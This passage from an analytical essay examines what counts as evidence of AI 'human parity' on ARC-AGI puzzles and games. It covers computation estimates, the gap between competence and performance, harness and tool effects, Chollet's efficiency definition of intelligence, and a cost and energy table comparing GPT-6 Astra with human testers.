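Drexler's ratio is the most careful version of the second inference. It depends on the task share, on the program doing the same job as people, and on other tasks needing about as little computation. The best argument for it is that programs need so little computation for several quite different tasks.

The easiest premise to get wrong is that a program with a human score does the same job as a person. Cognizant trained a network with only 75 million parameters on ARC puzzles. It solved about 76 per cent of the public evaluation set for ARC-AGI-1, with two attempts per puzzle, while people recruited online averaged 64 per cent. Training and answering together took just over four hours on one H100 chip. If the chip ran at full speed, that is about 1.5 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, or 4 × 10<sup>16</sup> for each of the 400 puzzles, even with training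 included.

The brain may need more computation than this for abstract reasoning. The same network design solved only about 17 per cent of ARC-AGI-2, which has the same format but harder rules. The network needs little computation at least partly because it does one narrow job, and Cognizant attributes its success to a design built around the structure of the puzzles. People solve the puzzles with a brain that can also read, cook and cross a road. A program's low computing needs are therefore better evidence about the brain if the program still works when the task changes.

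Evidence of this kind can still lower an estimate for a particular task. If a small program does everything people do at that task, then the task requires no more computation than the program uses, but this doesn't set a limit for the whole brain.

### Failing a task that children pass

The third inference assumes that children pass the task, that the machine's failure shows a missing ability, and that general intelligence requires that ability. Researchers often fail to test even the first assumption. BabyVision tested children on some of its puzzles, but ARC Prize's baseline for ARC-AGI-3 comes from about 500 members of the general public.

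For the second assumption, the cognitive scientist Chaz Firestone, in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020), distinguishes what a person or machine is capable of (competence) from what they do on a test (performance). Someone who knows a language well can still stumble over a sentence when tired. Firestone argues that a fair comparison should put similar constraints on both sides, for example by making people choose from the machine's list of labels, or by giving the machine images as blurred as those the eye delivers.

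GPT-5.6 Sol's low score on ARC-AGI-3 was partly due to how it was tested. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again from what remained. A person who forgot their reasoning after every move would probably do badly too. When OpenAI turned on settings that preserved the reasoning and summarised older material, the score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, with no change to the model's parameters.

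Claims of hidden competence can excuse any failure, since a better test might always reveal the missing ability. One safeguard is to ask whether the changed test gives the system knowledge of the task. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6, using a hand-built harness, scored 97.1 per cent on a game its builders knew and 0 per cent on an unfamiliar one. Much of the competence behind the high score came from the people who built the harness.

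Chollet takes a similar position. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rejects harnesses designed for the test but accepts general settings available to every customer, provided the settings and the cost are reported clearly.

Good performance can also be misleading. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, almost four times the previous record on the official leaderboard. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares this with results from Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning. On Witness, Opus 5 was statistically tied with two other models. Its gain over its predecessor was much smaller, and it did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, though the test can't show what data Anthropic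 used.

Even a real gap in competence doesn't settle whether a machine has general intelligence. Chollet argues that AI must lack something important as long as researchers can easily invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. This seems right if "general" means able to do everything that people can do, but we don't usually hold people to that standard. Someone with face blindness may fail to recognise a close friend's face, which a small child can do, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. A failure shows that the machine lacks parity on that task, and many unrelated failures would be much stronger evidence of a general weakness.

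### Heavy spending and tools

The last inference assumes that spending or tools replace the ability people have. They might instead be ways of using that ability, though sometimes they do replace it. ARC Prize says simple programs could reach up to 50 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 years before o3 by trying one possible rule after another. Such a program may find the right rule without anything like the insight of a person who sees it after two examples.

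*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) gives this argument a theoretical basis by defining intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Roughly, a system is more intelligent if it reaches the same skill on equally unfamiliar tasks with less built-in knowledge and less experience. By this definition, a chess program that needs millions of games to play well may have great skill but little intelligence.

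Deciding what counts as experience is difficult. A language model has seen far more text than any person can read, and may also have trained on thousands of similar puzzles. If all of that counts, the model looks very inefficient. But people start with a brain that evolved over hundreds of millions of years, which the definition treats as built-in knowledge. Chollet tries to make the comparison fair by using puzzles that require only basic ideas such as objects, counting and simple geometry. This limits what a solver needs to know, but it can't remove the extra practice a model may have had.

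A second objection is that people mean more by intelligence than efficient learning. A system that learned slowly and then proved a famous theorem has done something that a fast learner who never proved anything has not. Chollet can consistently reply that the proof shows skill, not intelligence, but anyone who wants to know what AI will do to science or jobs has good reason to care about skill, however the machine acquired it. Inefficient learning also matters less when millions of copies can share the result.

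Chollet's main definition doesn't directly support an inference from money either, because it concerns knowledge and experience. He mentions computation, time and energy as other kinds of efficiency one could measure. ARC-AGI-3's action counts fit the definition better than dollars do, because each action adds a little to the player's experience of the game. With its highest reasoning setting and the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead of AI in this kind of efficiency.

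The falling cost of solving ARC-AGI-1 puzzles is another reason for caution. When o3 scored 87.5 per cent in December 2024, it cost thousands of dollars per puzzle, but that was the cost of one model at one time, not the minimum for any machine. Even that o3 run scored fewer than 12 points higher than a cheaper one, despite using 170 times as many tokens.

Still, Astra's results give some support for treating high spending as a warning sign of a poor grasp of the game. With the standard harness, it spent $38,166 at its low reasoning setting and scored 17.5 per cent, but at its highest setting it spent only $26,098 and scored 62.7 per cent. Thinking more about each move probably saved money by avoiding useless moves.

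When a model uses tools, it matters who made them and what part of the task they do. In a separate test, ARC Prize let Astra write and run code. For a maze-like game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and a third for moving patrols, and used a fourth to check its predictions against what happened. Because Astra wrote these programs itself, they are good evidence that it can work out such a game and build what it needs, but poor evidence that it could trace a route through the maze by looking, as a person does. The human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

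### Filling in a complete claim

A claim of parity should state the task, the human baseline, the speed, the running cost, the energy used, the resources used for learning and the tools allowed. The table lists these for Astra's result on the semi-private ARC-AGI-3 games, with the provider adapter and the highest reasoning setting. Most of the figures come from ARC Prize, and the costs per game and the brain's energy use are calculated from them.

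| What to state | GPT-6 Astra | People |
|---|---|---|
| Task and result | Unfamiliar turn-based games, 98.6% | At least some people solved every game |
| Human baseline | Fewer actions on 96% of levels | Median of those who completed each level |
| Speed | No absolute time published | About 10 minutes per game attempted |
| Running cost | $17,332 in total, at least $158 per game | $12.78 per game attempted, plus $5 if completed |
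| Energy | Not published | About 12,000 joules per game, for the brain |
| Learning cost | Not published | Ordinary life experience, no training for the games |
| Tools | Preserved reasoning and condensed history | No code interpreter or scratch pad |

Astra costs at least $158 per game, because ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games and 25 are public, which leaves at most 110 for the semi-private set. At $158, Astra costs about nine times as much as a person who completes a game. But a tester's fee pays for time and willingness to take part, so it doesn't measure how much work the brain does.

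Energy would be a better comparison. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, ARC Prize prices the brain's energy at 0.067 cents per game. If only 1 per cent of Astra's $158 paid for electricity at the same rate, the machine would use more than 2,000 times as much energy as the brain. The 1 per cent is a guess, and the result could change a great deal if OpenAI published the actual figure.

The human baseline is fairly demanding because it leaves out people who gave up on a level. But the adapter may give the model a more reliable memory than people have, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how much similar material the model trained on. The table supports the claim that Astra can learn these games with fewer actions than a typical successful player, but it doesn't support parity in cost or energy, and it provides almost no evidence about low-level perception. ARC Prize doesn't call Astra a general intelligence,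 since the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world often lacks.

A single level of "human parity" would describe these models badly. GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a decades-old problem in mathematics, when it scored 7.8 per cent on games that ordinary people can learn in minutes. Faisal notes that by December AI had also helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis and had solved the forced version of the Navier–Stokes problem. Very few mathematicians have ever proved anything comparable, so "human-level" now understates what the best models can do in mathematics. Yet in mid-2026 the same companies' models were below human level on some visual puzzles.
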